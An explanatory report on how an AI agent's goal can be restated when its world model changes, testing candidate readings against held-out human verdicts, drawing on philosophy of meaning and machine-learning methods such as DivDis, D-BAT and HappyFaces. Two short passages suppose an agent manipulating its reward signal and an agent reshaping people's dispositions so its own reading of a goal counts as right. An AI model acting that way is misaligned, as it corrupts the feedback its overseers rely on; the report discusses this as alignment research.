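# Human judgments as a test of goals transferred to a new world model

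## Goals, world models and the idea of checking a transfer against people

An artificial agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, called an ontology in older writing, which describes what the world contains and how the agent's actions change it. The goal is usually stated in the model's terms. For example, "keep this room at 20 degrees" assumes a model that includes rooms and temperatures. If the agent later adopts a better model with different terms, someone has to restate the goal, and several restatements may agree about everything the agent has met so far. One way to choose among them is to set some new cases aside, ask people what the goal implies about each, and see which restatement gives the same answers.

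### Goals in the vocabulary of a model

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a world model as having two parts. One part links the hidden states of the world to the observations an agent receives. The other gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The definition does not require the model to be correct. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a harmless goal, but its map labels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

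*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a set of states the agent should bring about, together with a time condition, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a sequence of repairs on a broken machine or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. A goal is a selection from the model's list of states, so "has alerted an engineer" refers to something only if the model includes engineers.

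Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent must have a model of its environment, assuming that the environment is finite and the agent fully observes it. If an agent does well enough across a wide range of multi-step goals, an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The bound on the error in those recovered probabilities shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n, where n is the length of the chains of sub-goals the agent can manage, so a more capable agent needs a more accurate model. The theorem assumes a fixed list of states, however, and does not cover what happens when that list changes. Levine also holds the model fixed while the agent's beliefs change, and notes in a footnote that real agents revise the model too.

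### When the model changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the classic statement of the problem. An agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. If the agent is then given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent predicts the world better but can no longer rank the futures it predicts. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

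One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

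De Blanc instead translates the goal from the old model to the new one. The goal is a function U that gives each state of the old model, O₀, a value. If φ maps the states of the new model, O₁, back to those of O₀, then applying φ first and U second gives every new state a value. The map can be uncertain, spreading one new state over several old ones. De Blanc's algorithm searches for φ and a companion map in the other direction that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible.

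De Blanc tested the method on a tiny example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five squares. Before giving the result, De Blanc writes that the sensible answer is to stand at the right-hand end or perhaps, at a stretch, one step short of it. The best of ten runs matched the new right end with the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the translated goal gave full value to the right end and none to anywhere else. De Blanc accepted this result because it agreed with "our intuitions". This already checks a transferred goal against human judgment, though with a single case and with the method's designer as the judge.

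At the end of the paper, de Blanc observes that people go through ontological crises too. He recommends finding out what cognitive algorithms they use to get through them, because knowing how humans reinterpret their values may help anyone who wants to build agents that maximise those values. Comparing a translated goal with people's judgments requires less knowledge, since it uses only the answers people reach and not how they reach them.

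### The case of death

The problem also arises in cases more ordinary than quantum physics. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), gives the standard everyday example. According to the primer, people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because the heart stopping, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all happened together. People used the heart because it was the easiest of these to measure. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day, so a police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

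Stuart Armstrong, one of the primer's authors, calls what happened here model splintering: features that used to occur together no longer do, so the concept based on them no longer clearly applies. Concept extrapolation repairs this by extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues apply this to an AI designed to prevent deaths, which would need to extend the concept of "death" safely to circumstances its designers never saw. They expect the concept to splinter again if anyone learns to reconstruct brains. They also hold that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features and can splinter in the same way. This is a strong claim, and the rest of this report does not rely on it.

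De Blanc's agent changes its beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, whereas surgery changed the world and the concept had to change with it. This difference matters little for checking a translation, because in both cases there are states that the old goal didn't cover.

The history of the concept of death is also less tidy than the primer's version. According to the encyclopedia entry *Death, Definition and Determination of*, a Harvard Medical School committee recommended in 1968 that doctors accept the death of the whole brain as sufficient evidence that a patient has died. American practice then added this standard to the older heart-and-lung criteria, which doctors still use in the vast majority of cases. In November, Stein (2026) reported in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* that bioethicists worry about a method of retrieving organs that keeps blood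 flowing through them. The dead donor rule requires that a donor be dead before surgeons take vital organs, so whether surgeons may take them depends on what counts as dead.

Suppose, then, that an agent has the goal "prevent deaths", learned from ordinary life, and that its new world model describes bodies, brains and computers in far finer detail. Three ways of restating the goal will serve as a running example:

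- The heart reading: a person has died when the heart has stopped.
- The brain reading: a person has died when the brain has permanently ceased to function.
- The information reading: a person has died when the information that made up their memories and character is lost beyond recovery.

The heart and brain readings are rough versions of the circulatory-respiratory and whole-brain standards in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*. The heart reading is deliberately crude. It omits "irreversibly", which a doctor would add, because people had little need of the word before stopped hearts could be restarted. The information reading follows Cryonics Archive's essay *The Terminus of the Self*, which argues that the capacity for consciousness is irreversibly gone only once the information critical to a person's identity is irretrievable. That view suits cryonics,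 the practice of preserving the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, but a restatement qualifies if it fits the familiar cases, whoever proposes it.

### The test

We keep de Blanc's symbols and assume that the goal assigns yes or no to each state, for example according to whether a particular person has died. Some states of the new model O₁ correspond so plainly to states of the old one that nobody disputes what the goal implies about them. We call these the familiar states. A candidate reading is a rule that assigns yes or no to every state of O₁ and agrees with the original goal on all the familiar ones. We write the candidates as T₁ to T_N.

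Many rules always fit the familiar cases perfectly. With only ten unfamiliar states and two possible answers for each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such rules. Most are contrived and of no interest, but fit alone cannot exclude them. In practice, someone has to propose a short list of sensible candidates and then find evidence to choose between them. Machine-learning researchers have tried the same two steps, mostly on images and games. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), for instance, presents a method that learns several possible meanings of a set of labels and uses a few further labels to pick one.

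The evidence here consists of held-out verdicts. Take m new cases, x₁ to x_m, and for each one record a person's judgment, v₁ to v_m. The agreement score of a candidate reading is the share of verdicts it matches:

A(T) = (number of cases j for which T(x_j) = v_j) / m

"Held-out" judgments are ones that nobody used to build the candidates or to choose among them before the test. If the designers had looked up what people think about ventilator patients and written the brain reading to fit, its success on such a patient would show only that the designers had copied those judgments correctly.

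Applied to four cases, the three readings of death give these answers:

| Case | Heart reading | Brain reading | Information reading | What the case separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary corpse | dead | dead | dead | nothing |
| A patient whose heart surgeons have stopped during an operation | dead | alive | alive | heart from the other two |
| A brain-dead patient on a ventilator | alive | dead | dead | heart from the other two |
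| A person whose body is gone but whose scanned mind still runs on a computer | dead | dead | alive | information from the other two |

The ventilator row must assume that the patient's brain has broken down so far that no technology could recover its memories. Otherwise the brain and information readings might differ here too, since Cryonics Archive argues that a brain can lose function without losing information.

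Suppose people judge the corpse dead, the surgical patient alive and the ventilator patient dead. The heart reading matches one of these three verdicts, while the brain and information readings match all three. Only the scanned mind can distinguish the brain reading from the information reading, however many cases of the first three kinds are added. If people judge the scanned person alive, the scores over the four cases are 0.25 for the heart reading, 0.75 for the brain reading and 1 for the information reading. If they judge the person dead, the scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.75, so this one verdict determines whether the brain or the information reading scores higher.

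A case separates two readings if they give different answers to it. On any other case, both readings match the verdict or both miss it, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. With yes-or-no answers, exactly one of the two readings is right about each separating case, so if k of the m cases separate them, their scores can differ by at most k/m. The other cases are still evidence about each reading individually, but they don't help in choosing between the two. For example, all three readings of death would score well on a thousand held-out corpses. Levine describes the same problem in an imagined tool for proving inequalities, which passes its held-out examples because they reuse the forms it was trained on.

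The choice of reading changes what an agent that prevents deaths would do. On the heart reading, it would try to stop the operation. On the brain reading, it would have no reason to protect the computer running the scanned person. On the information reading, wiping that computer would be a death, but destroying a healthy body might not be if a good scan existed.

### Why ask people

*Value generalisation 2* (Armstrong, 2026) argues that the world supplies a ground truth for empirical models but none for values. An agent can check its beliefs about atoms by experiment, but not the meaning of its goal. If it finds the concept "human" useless for prediction, it can drop the concept from its predictions and model atoms directly, but it still needs the concept for a goal about humans. No measurement of the scanned person's computer, however precise, will reveal whether "prevent deaths" was supposed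 to cover switching it off.

The structure of the two models does not look sufficient either. De Blanc's search would return some old state for the scanned person, but it is unclear which, because the person resembles someone living in conversation and someone cremated in every bodily respect. The result would presumably depend on how much of each model deals with talk and how much with bodies, which is an odd basis for deciding whether someone counts as alive. Levine points to more principled work on translation by Wentworth and Lorell, who give conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into one another. Where those conditions hold, part of the mapping may follow from the models themselves. But an agent that replaced its model because the old one predicted badly may not meet them, and even a perfect translation of "heart", "brain"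 and "memory" would leave open which of them the goal was about.

People's verdicts don't depend on the world models or the transfer between them, so they can be evidence against a transfer. They are also relevant because people set the goal and gave the word "death" whatever meaning it has, though whether a new verdict reports that meaning or helps to settle it is a further question. Raters can give a verdict without a definition: most people could not state a rule for death that fits all four rows of the table, but they would say without much hesitation that the patient in surgery is alive.

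## What a person's verdict is evidence of

Suppose a rater is asked about the person whose scanned mind runs on a computer and answers "alive". This answer raises the information reading's agreement score and lowers the brain reading's. Whether it is also a reason to prefer the information reading depends on what the rater was doing in giving it, which an evaluator could interpret in three ways.

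The rater may have reported what "prevent deaths" meant all along, which we call the reporting view. Or the goal may have left the case open, so that the rater settled it, as a judge does when applying an old statute to a new machine (the settling view). Or the rater may have forecast what they would say if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for long enough (the forecasting view).

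| View | A mistaken verdict | Disagreement between two people | What the agreement score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | contradicts what the goal already meant | at least one of them is wrong | the reading's accuracy, so far as the raters are accurate themselves |
| Settling | rests on a false picture of the case, or breaks with something already settled | they have made different choices, and perhaps neither is wrong | how closely the reading matches choices the raters have just made |
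| Forecasting | differs from what the rater would say after full information and reflection | one of them has forecast badly, or they would still differ after reflecting | how closely the reading matches people's guesses at their own considered answers |

The choice affects how to run the test as well as how to read it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters answer "alive" on some case. On the reporting view, the evaluator has a noisy measurement and can improve it by asking more people, provided that their errors are independent and each is right more often than not. On the settling view, asking more people adds voters but doesn't make the result more accurate. On the forecasting view, ten people who have spent a week on the question may provide better evidence than a thousand who have spent a minute.

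### When the world fixes the meaning

The reporting view needs something that could have fixed the goal's meaning for cases nobody had thought about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's candidate was the world itself. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he disputed the traditional doctrine that a term's meaning is a concept in the mind. He imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A visitor from Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, would have called it "water". Putnam held that the visitor would have been wrong, because "water" already referred to the stuff in Earth's lakes and to anything else of the same nature, whatever that nature turned out to be.

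A panel of raters from 1750 would therefore all have agreed and been wrong. Reading "water" as "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes" would have earned a perfect agreement score on that planet. So even on the reporting view, a high score is only as reliable as the raters' knowledge of whatever fixes the meaning.

It is unclear how many goals contain words of this kind. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, ask what makes a word a natural-kind term (one that picks out a class that exists in nature, independently of how people sort things) and whose intentions decide whether it is one. They point out that people classify things for many purposes; for example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Putnam granted that importance depends on interests, but thought the important properties are normally structural: what a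 thing consists of and how its parts fit together. Shapiro and Roberts reply that non-scientific purposes also help determine what a word applies to.

Putnam's defenders can appeal to deference. Shapiro and Roberts cite Daniel Lassiter's suggestion that natural-kind terms are those for which speakers are disposed to defer to certain members of their community, presumably scientists. An evaluator could check whether raters defer in this way. If they withdraw a verdict about gold after hearing a chemist's analysis, they were trying to report something beyond their own opinion. People defer to doctors about whether a heart has stopped, but it is much less clear that they would defer to anyone about whether the scanned person is alive.

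### The mass of a fast object

Even in physics, where people defer most readily, the world may not pick out a single referent. The standard example comes from the philosopher Hartry Field's paper *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Physicists after Einstein can distinguish an object's rest mass, m₀, from its relativistic mass, m, which grows with its speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

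Here c is the speed of light. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Field argued that "mass", as Newtonian physicists used the word, partially referred to both quantities but did not determinately refer to either.

Suppose a Newtonian physicist gives an agent the goal "keep this object's mass under 1.1 kg", and the object has a rest mass of 1 kg. At 0.6 of light speed, its relativistic mass is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg, so the object satisfies the goal if "mass" means rest mass and violates it if "mass" means relativistic mass. The two readings give the same answer at every speed below about 0.417c. At 30 kilometres per second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two masses differ by only about five millionths of a gram. Every object for which a Newtonian was likely to set such a goal was therefore a familiar case.

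Now imagine that an evaluator puts the fast object to a panel of physicists from 1850. Newtonian theory gives them several ways of working out a mass, and at everyday speeds these all agree. At 0.6c they come apart:

| What the physicist goes by | True value at 0.6c (in kilograms, with c = 1) | Newtonian rule | Mass | Under 1.1 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's mass at rest | 1 | mass does not change with speed | 1.00 kg | yes |
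| Its momentum, p | 0.75 | m = p/v | 1.25 kg | no |
| Its kinetic energy, E | 0.25 | m = 2E/v² | 1.39 kg | no |
| The force, F, that gives it an acceleration a in its direction of travel | F/a = 1.95 | m = F/a | 1.95 kg | no |

Each rule is sound Newtonian physics, so the panel's verdict would depend on which measurement the evaluator happened to supply. The rest-mass reading would score 1 if the panel learned only the speed and the mass at rest, and the relativistic reading would score 1 if it learned only the speed and the momentum. Physicists who worked from kinetic energy would also give the relativistic reading full credit, although they would calculate 1.39 kg, which neither reading gives. If Field is right, none of these verdicts would reflect a meaning that was already there.

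The panel could still have told the evaluator what the limit was for. If it was meant to limit how much metal the object contained, rest mass matters. If a magnet had to bend the object's path, relativistic mass matters, because the sideways force needed for a given acceleration is proportional to it. A physicist in 1850 could have explained the limit's purpose without knowing any relativity. Verdicts about purpose could thus have settled the goal while leaving the word "mass" as indeterminate as before. This doesn't work when people want something for its own sake, as they may want to prevent deaths.

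Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, but that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, went further than Field. He held that some successive theories have no common language into which anyone could fully translate both, which would mean that neither reading of "mass" fully translates the old goal.

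Armstrong's view is closer to Papineau's. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the host asked whether there had been many ways to carry energy and inertial mass over into relativity, and Armstrong answered "not really". His example of a concept with more than one successor was temperature, which led to both a quantity in physics and the study of how hot or cold things feel. He added that physics may look tidier than it was because people have discarded the alternatives. That seems right for "mass", because most physicists today use the word only for rest mass, which makes it easy to forget that there was a choice.

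### Cases that a meaning leaves open

A classic source for the settling view is the idea of open texture, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's examples include a cat that grows to a gigantic size, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Putnam's followers would disagree about the second example, because they would expect further science to show whether the substance was gold.

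Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but anyone who needs a sharper word can stipulate a height. Nobody can remove open texture this way, because nobody knows in advance where the next gap in a word's meaning will appear. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which people had little trouble applying until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the foetus and a third bring up the child. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of the three is the real mother.

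The scanned person looks more like this than like Putnam's water. If so, the rater had no verdict of any kind before being asked, and no candidate reading could have been right or wrong about it. A second panel might settle the case the other way without being mistaken. The verdicts would still matter as decisions, because the people who set a goal presumably have the authority to extend it, but an evaluator would have to ask whether these raters had that authority.

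Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not adequately separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Waismann's cat example shows why someone might object. He asks whether a person who has seen and stroked the animal next door can be absolutely certain that it is a cat, given that it might later grow gigantic. That possibility may show only that the person is not certain, and leave the meaning of "cat" definite. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to give much weight to the talk of verification in this example, and their own definition doesn't mention knowledge. The "mother" example supports their view, since someone could know everything about the three women and still have no answer.

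Shapiro and Roberts describe three ways speakers respond to such a case. They may decide it one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Only the first response gives a yes or a no. A rater who says that the scanned person is "bodily dead but personally alive" has coined new terms, and an evaluator who accepts only a yes or a no discards that answer.

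Sometimes the question has to change. Before 1905, physicists assumed that two events either were simultaneous or were not. Einstein showed that the answer depends on the observer's frame of reference. If an evaluator in 1900 had asked people whether two distant flashes were simultaneous, the only good reply would have been "for which observer?", and hardly anyone could have given it. Waismann denied that Einstein had discovered something about how people used "simultaneous", since in 1905 the word had only one use. He also thought that "same meaning" is too vague for us to say, in many such cases, whether a word's meaning has changed. If that is right, there is no sharp line between raters who report a meaning and raters who extend it. An evaluator can still get some idea of which they think they are doing by asking them whether someone who answered differently would be mistaken.

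### Rules that past use does not determine

Open texture concerns unusual cases, but an argument in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein would extend the problem to every case. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both rules, but under the quus rule the answer should have been 5.

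Kripke's sceptic goes beyond the familiar point that many rules fit the same cases, and claims that no other fact about the person determines which rule they were following. The person may once have explained the rule as "count on from the first number", but those words can be reinterpreted in the same way. Their disposition to say 125 doesn't settle the rule either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and we can't identify those mistakes without already knowing which rule they were trying to follow. The sceptic concludes, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that the meanings and references of terms are not determinate. If so, a rater never had a determinate meaning to report.

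Kripke's Wittgenstein responds by looking to the community. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. On this account, the agreement score is a fairly good measure of correctness, because correctness is mostly agreement with other people. But this holds only where people share a practice, as they do for sums like 68 + 57 but do not yet for scanned minds.

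Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a version of the sceptic's case to Armstrong. Someone who seems to want a high bank balance might really want one only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and want a low balance after that. Armstrong replied that we should ignore sudden flips like this unless something points to them, because a person who really wanted one ought to show it in what they say or do.

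The evaluator needs only raters who find the same continuations natural, and does not have to refute a sceptic who says that people could interpret the rule "no sudden flips" in deviant ways too. Armstrong remarks that human judgment is very clear about which changes are irrelevant. That is true for the length of the blockchain, but people would argue about whether the scanned person's loss of a body is a relevant change.

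Shapiro and Roberts think that open texture would lead to Kripke's general scepticism only for someone who insists that a word's meaning, together with the facts, must decide every conceivable case. They require only that a word be clear in the situations in which people actually use it. An evaluator can reasonably take the same position and treat past use as settling the ordinary cases but leaving some of the strange ones open. However, an agent with a new world model may bring about the strange cases itself.

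### Verdicts as forecasts

On the forecasting view, a verdict can be mistaken even if the goal had no settled meaning. The view's philosophical basis is the dispositional theory of value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published 1989) defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. Lewis called the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, and *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) reports that he elsewhere called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". But he denied that whatever we think about value is automatically true, since people can be wrong about what they would value under ideal conditions. Michael Smith, who holds a related theory, makes the forecast explicit by saying that to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it if fully rational.

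Lewis lists five questions that the definition leaves unanswered: what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what modal status the equivalence has, which bears on what would be valuable if people were different. An evaluator faces most of them too. A rater who is asked "Is this person dead?" gives a classification, but one who is asked "Should the agent have prevented this?" expresses something closer to valuing, and the same rater could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. "We" might be the raters, the people who set the goal, or everyone the agent affects.

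Whether different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed matters when an agent can influence people. Lewis says that the theory does not quite imply this, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort". If the right reading is whatever people would endorse on reflection, an agent could make its own reading right by changing what people are disposed to endorse. The evaluator can prevent this by tying the standard to the dispositions people had before the agent began to act.

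A more basic objection is that the forecast is uninformative if an evaluator counts conditions as ideal when they lead people to the right answers. Kripke's sceptic rejected the appeal to dispositions for the same reason. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the related problem that any system that learns its final values seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another.

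An evaluator can meet this objection by specifying the conditions without mentioning the answer. Lewis required the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing being judged. For the scanned person, the evaluator might require an explanation of how the scan works, a month to think and several long conversations with scanned people, if any exist. Specifying the conditions also makes the forecasting view partly testable, because the evaluator can put a few raters through them and see how often their first verdicts predicted their later ones.

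People may still disagree after the most thorough reflection anyone can arrange. If half of them would still say "dead", then either the goal has no single correct extension or it has a different one for each person. A dispositional theorist can accept the second option and say that a goal belongs to whoever set it. That answer is tolerable for an agent with one principal, but much less helpful for one that is supposed to prevent deaths on behalf of a whole country.

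### Doing as well as a person when no answer is correct

Armstrong argued in 2026 that values, unlike empirical models, have no ground truth. His argument leaves little room for the reporting view. He had already said in the AXRP interview that human value has no true essence for anyone to reach. He concluded that theory shows neither that extending our values must succeed nor that it must fail. He thinks some extensions have succeeded, such as the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. His research programme aims for an AI that generalises human values at least as well as any human would, and for people to be able to test this and, to some extent, prove it.

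Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, reaches a similar position from machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, a common approach, infers the reward people are pursuing from what they do. When a reader pointed out that these methods usually allow for human error, Saarinen replied that a model of error still seems to assume an ultimate reward function from which people stray. The same is true of an evaluator who averages out the noise in people's verdicts. Saarinen doubts that such a function exists, because small changes in context alter which value should guide us. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. People can still act rightly or wrongly in particular situations, so Saarinen concludes that values are correct locally and not globally.

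Saarinen reviews three proposals for choosing well under these conditions, two of which formalize views of a verdict. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms model something close to settling. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, and each estimates how much Alice stands to gain relative to Bob. One or both of them then move towards the other's estimate until the two match. Suppose Alice starts at 2 and Bob at 0.5. If Bob does most of the moving, they might meet at 1.5, and Alice gets the cookie. If Alice does, they might meet at 0.8, and Bob gets it. Either way, they agree fully without having discovered anything. Saarinen objects that two people who could safely rob a bank might equally agree to rob it.

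Richard Pettigrew's proposal is closer to forecasting, since it gives weight to what a person's future self will want. In Saarinen's example, someone is deciding whether to save 15% or 10% of their income. Their future, present and past selves give saving 15% scores of 10, 6 and 3, and saving 10% scores of 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% wins by 20 points to 19. If the future self has half the weight and the others a quarter each, saving 15% wins by 7.25 to 6. The choice of weights also matters for a rater who would say "dead" today and "alive" after a month of reflection. Lewis's theory favours the later answer, but a month among scanned people may have changed the rater's values as well as their knowledge, and Saarinen notes that nothing in Pettigrew's method guarantees that a future self's values will be good ones.

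Saarinen prefers a proposal by Abram Demski. In it, people first rank the possible actions in some task and choose a set of question-answering systems that they expect to behave well. Systems from that set then propose new sets and judge one another's proposals, repeating this until the set stops changing. Saarinen likes the proposal because it includes a notion of improvement and never treats any value as final. But the process starts with people's ranking of the actions, so the first round still relies on human verdicts to determine which systems are good.

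Armstrong and Saarinen thus both still speak of doing well after giving up the idea of a correct target. This is coherent. A foreigner, for example, can speak English as well as a native, although only the practice of English speakers makes anyone's English correct. But Armstrong cannot define good feedback by its target, because on his own account there is no real human value function. In the interview, he nevertheless says that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards the "real" human value function, though he puts "real" in quotation marks and adds that one should not start out thinking this way.

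If the standard is human practice, "at least as well as a human" can be a lower bar than it seems, because a reading can outscore every individual simply by siding with the majority. Suppose seven of ten people call the scanned person alive. A reading that also calls the person alive matches seven of the ten verdicts, while each of the ten people matches at most six of the other nine.

The standard does better at excluding bad readings. Armstrong says that for most people, the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined, and that they could reasonably give many different answers. Yet few of those answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. Similarly, held-out verdicts can show that a reading falls outside the range people would accept, even where they can't distinguish among the readings within it.

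A person who generalises well also notices when a question has no answer yet. When asked about Blackburn's three women, a competent speaker asks which kind of mother you mean. An agent that generalised as well as a person would sometimes have to respond like that, but a score that counts only matching yes and no answers would give it no credit.

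## Choosing test cases and deciding how many verdicts to collect

Of the four cases in the table about death, only the scanned mind separated the brain reading from the information reading. Evaluators who use only the cases the agent meets may never see one like it, so they have to look for separating cases on purpose. They also need to estimate how many verdicts on such cases are enough. Machine-learning researchers have worked on both problems, mostly with pictures whose labels fit more than one meaning.

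Their usual procedure automates both proposing readings and choosing between them. A program learns several readings that fit the labelled examples but differ on new ones. A person then judges a few of the cases on which the readings differ, and the program keeps the reading that best matches those answers.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an apocryphal story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It sorted these perfectly by brightness, but failed on new photographs in which brightness was a less reliable guide. Their method then produced a second classifier consistent with the same labels and selected the two new photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most. A person can tell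 from those two photographs which classifier detects tanks.

### HappyFaces

Aligned AI, the company behind this work, turned the task into a benchmark called HappyFaces in 2022. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures the word always matches the face, so the labels could refer to either. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations. A program has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the post that announced the benchmark, defines the mix rate as the share of pictures in which word and face clash. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the program has fewer pictures that distinguish the expression from the word.

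The final scoring uses equal numbers of the four combinations. The post warns that mostly random behaviour can reach a score of 0.75. Word and face match in half of the scoring pictures, and any classifier that fits the labelled examples should get those right. If it guesses on the other half, it gets half of those right on average, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Two classifiers that have both learned to read the word also average 0.75, since one scores 1 and the other 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to an agreement score. If only a tenth of the held-out cases separate two readings, a rule that guesses on those cases and follows the familiar pattern elsewhere would average 0.95.

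The benchmark's two targets were to get both classifiers above 0.9 at the lowest possible mix rate and to get the highest possible average over mix rates from 0 to 30%. At launch, the best results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903.

A reader of the post asked how to stop competitors from cropping the pictures to train one classifier only on faces and the other only on words. The reply was to ask them not to, because cropping relies on a person's knowledge of what the features are. Another reader pointed out that someone building a real safety system ought to use that knowledge. The second reader seems right in the case of a transferred goal, as long as the verdicts stay held out.

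### Training a program to find rival readings

*Diversify and Disambiguate* called its method DivDis. It trains one neural network with several "heads", each of which gives its own answer to every case. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

loss = Σᵢ fit(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ reg(i)

The fit term is head i's error on the labelled examples. MI is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled examples, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The optional reg term discourages a head from giving the same answer to every example. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

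The MI term penalises a head whose answers are predictable from another's, even if the two disagree on every new case. Rewarding disagreement alone would be simpler, but a head could earn that reward by copying another on the familiar cases and giving the opposite answer on every new one. Both heads would then rely on the same feature, and the copy would be as contrived as Kripke's "quus".

The best-known result comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Bird and background match in 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. For a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, *Diversify and Disambiguate* removed the 240 exceptions, so that "classify the bird" and "classify the background" fitted the labels equally well. A normally trained network got 7.0% right in its worst group, where bird and background clash. This was far below the 50%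 expected from guessing, because the network had learned to classify the background. The paper's method, DivDis, which trains two heads and here used 16 further labels to choose between them, got 82.4%.

Most of that gain depended on having a good candidate to choose. When the experimenters trained two networks independently and picked the better one with the same selection step, they got 36.0%. Held-out verdicts are useful for choosing a reading only if a good one is already among the candidates.

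The number of heads matters too. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph, and any of the four could explain the labels. With four heads, the best head for each feature scored 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4% respectively; guessing would score 50%. DivDis therefore found the simplest feature, the digit, easily but barely found the hardest, the photograph, for which the upper bound was 68.7%. An evaluator who relies on such a method may miss the subtle reading that people had in mind.

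In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained their models one after the other. In their method, D-BAT, the second model has to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on new data. In a test on coloured digits, where colour and shape explained the labels equally well, the better of the two models recognised 90.2% of digits in random colours, compared with 12.3% for a model trained normally. On tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. They acknowledge that the method fails when it is easier to tell new data from old than to learn another feature. The second model can then become the reversed copy that DivDis was designed to avoid.

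### How often should the readings disagree?

Both methods implicitly assume a particular mix rate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correct pair of readings achieves the lowest possible D-BAT penalty only if the readings disagree on every new case. For DivDis, they must disagree exactly as often as two independent answers would, which is half the time when yes and no are equally common.

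Real concepts may differ much less often than that. Suppose a tenth of the people in an agent's new data count as dead under the heart reading, and a tenth under the brain reading. If the two readings were independent, they would disagree about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of people. If they actually disagree about only one person in a thousand, DivDis would penalise the correct pair, and might prefer an odder pair that disagrees more often.

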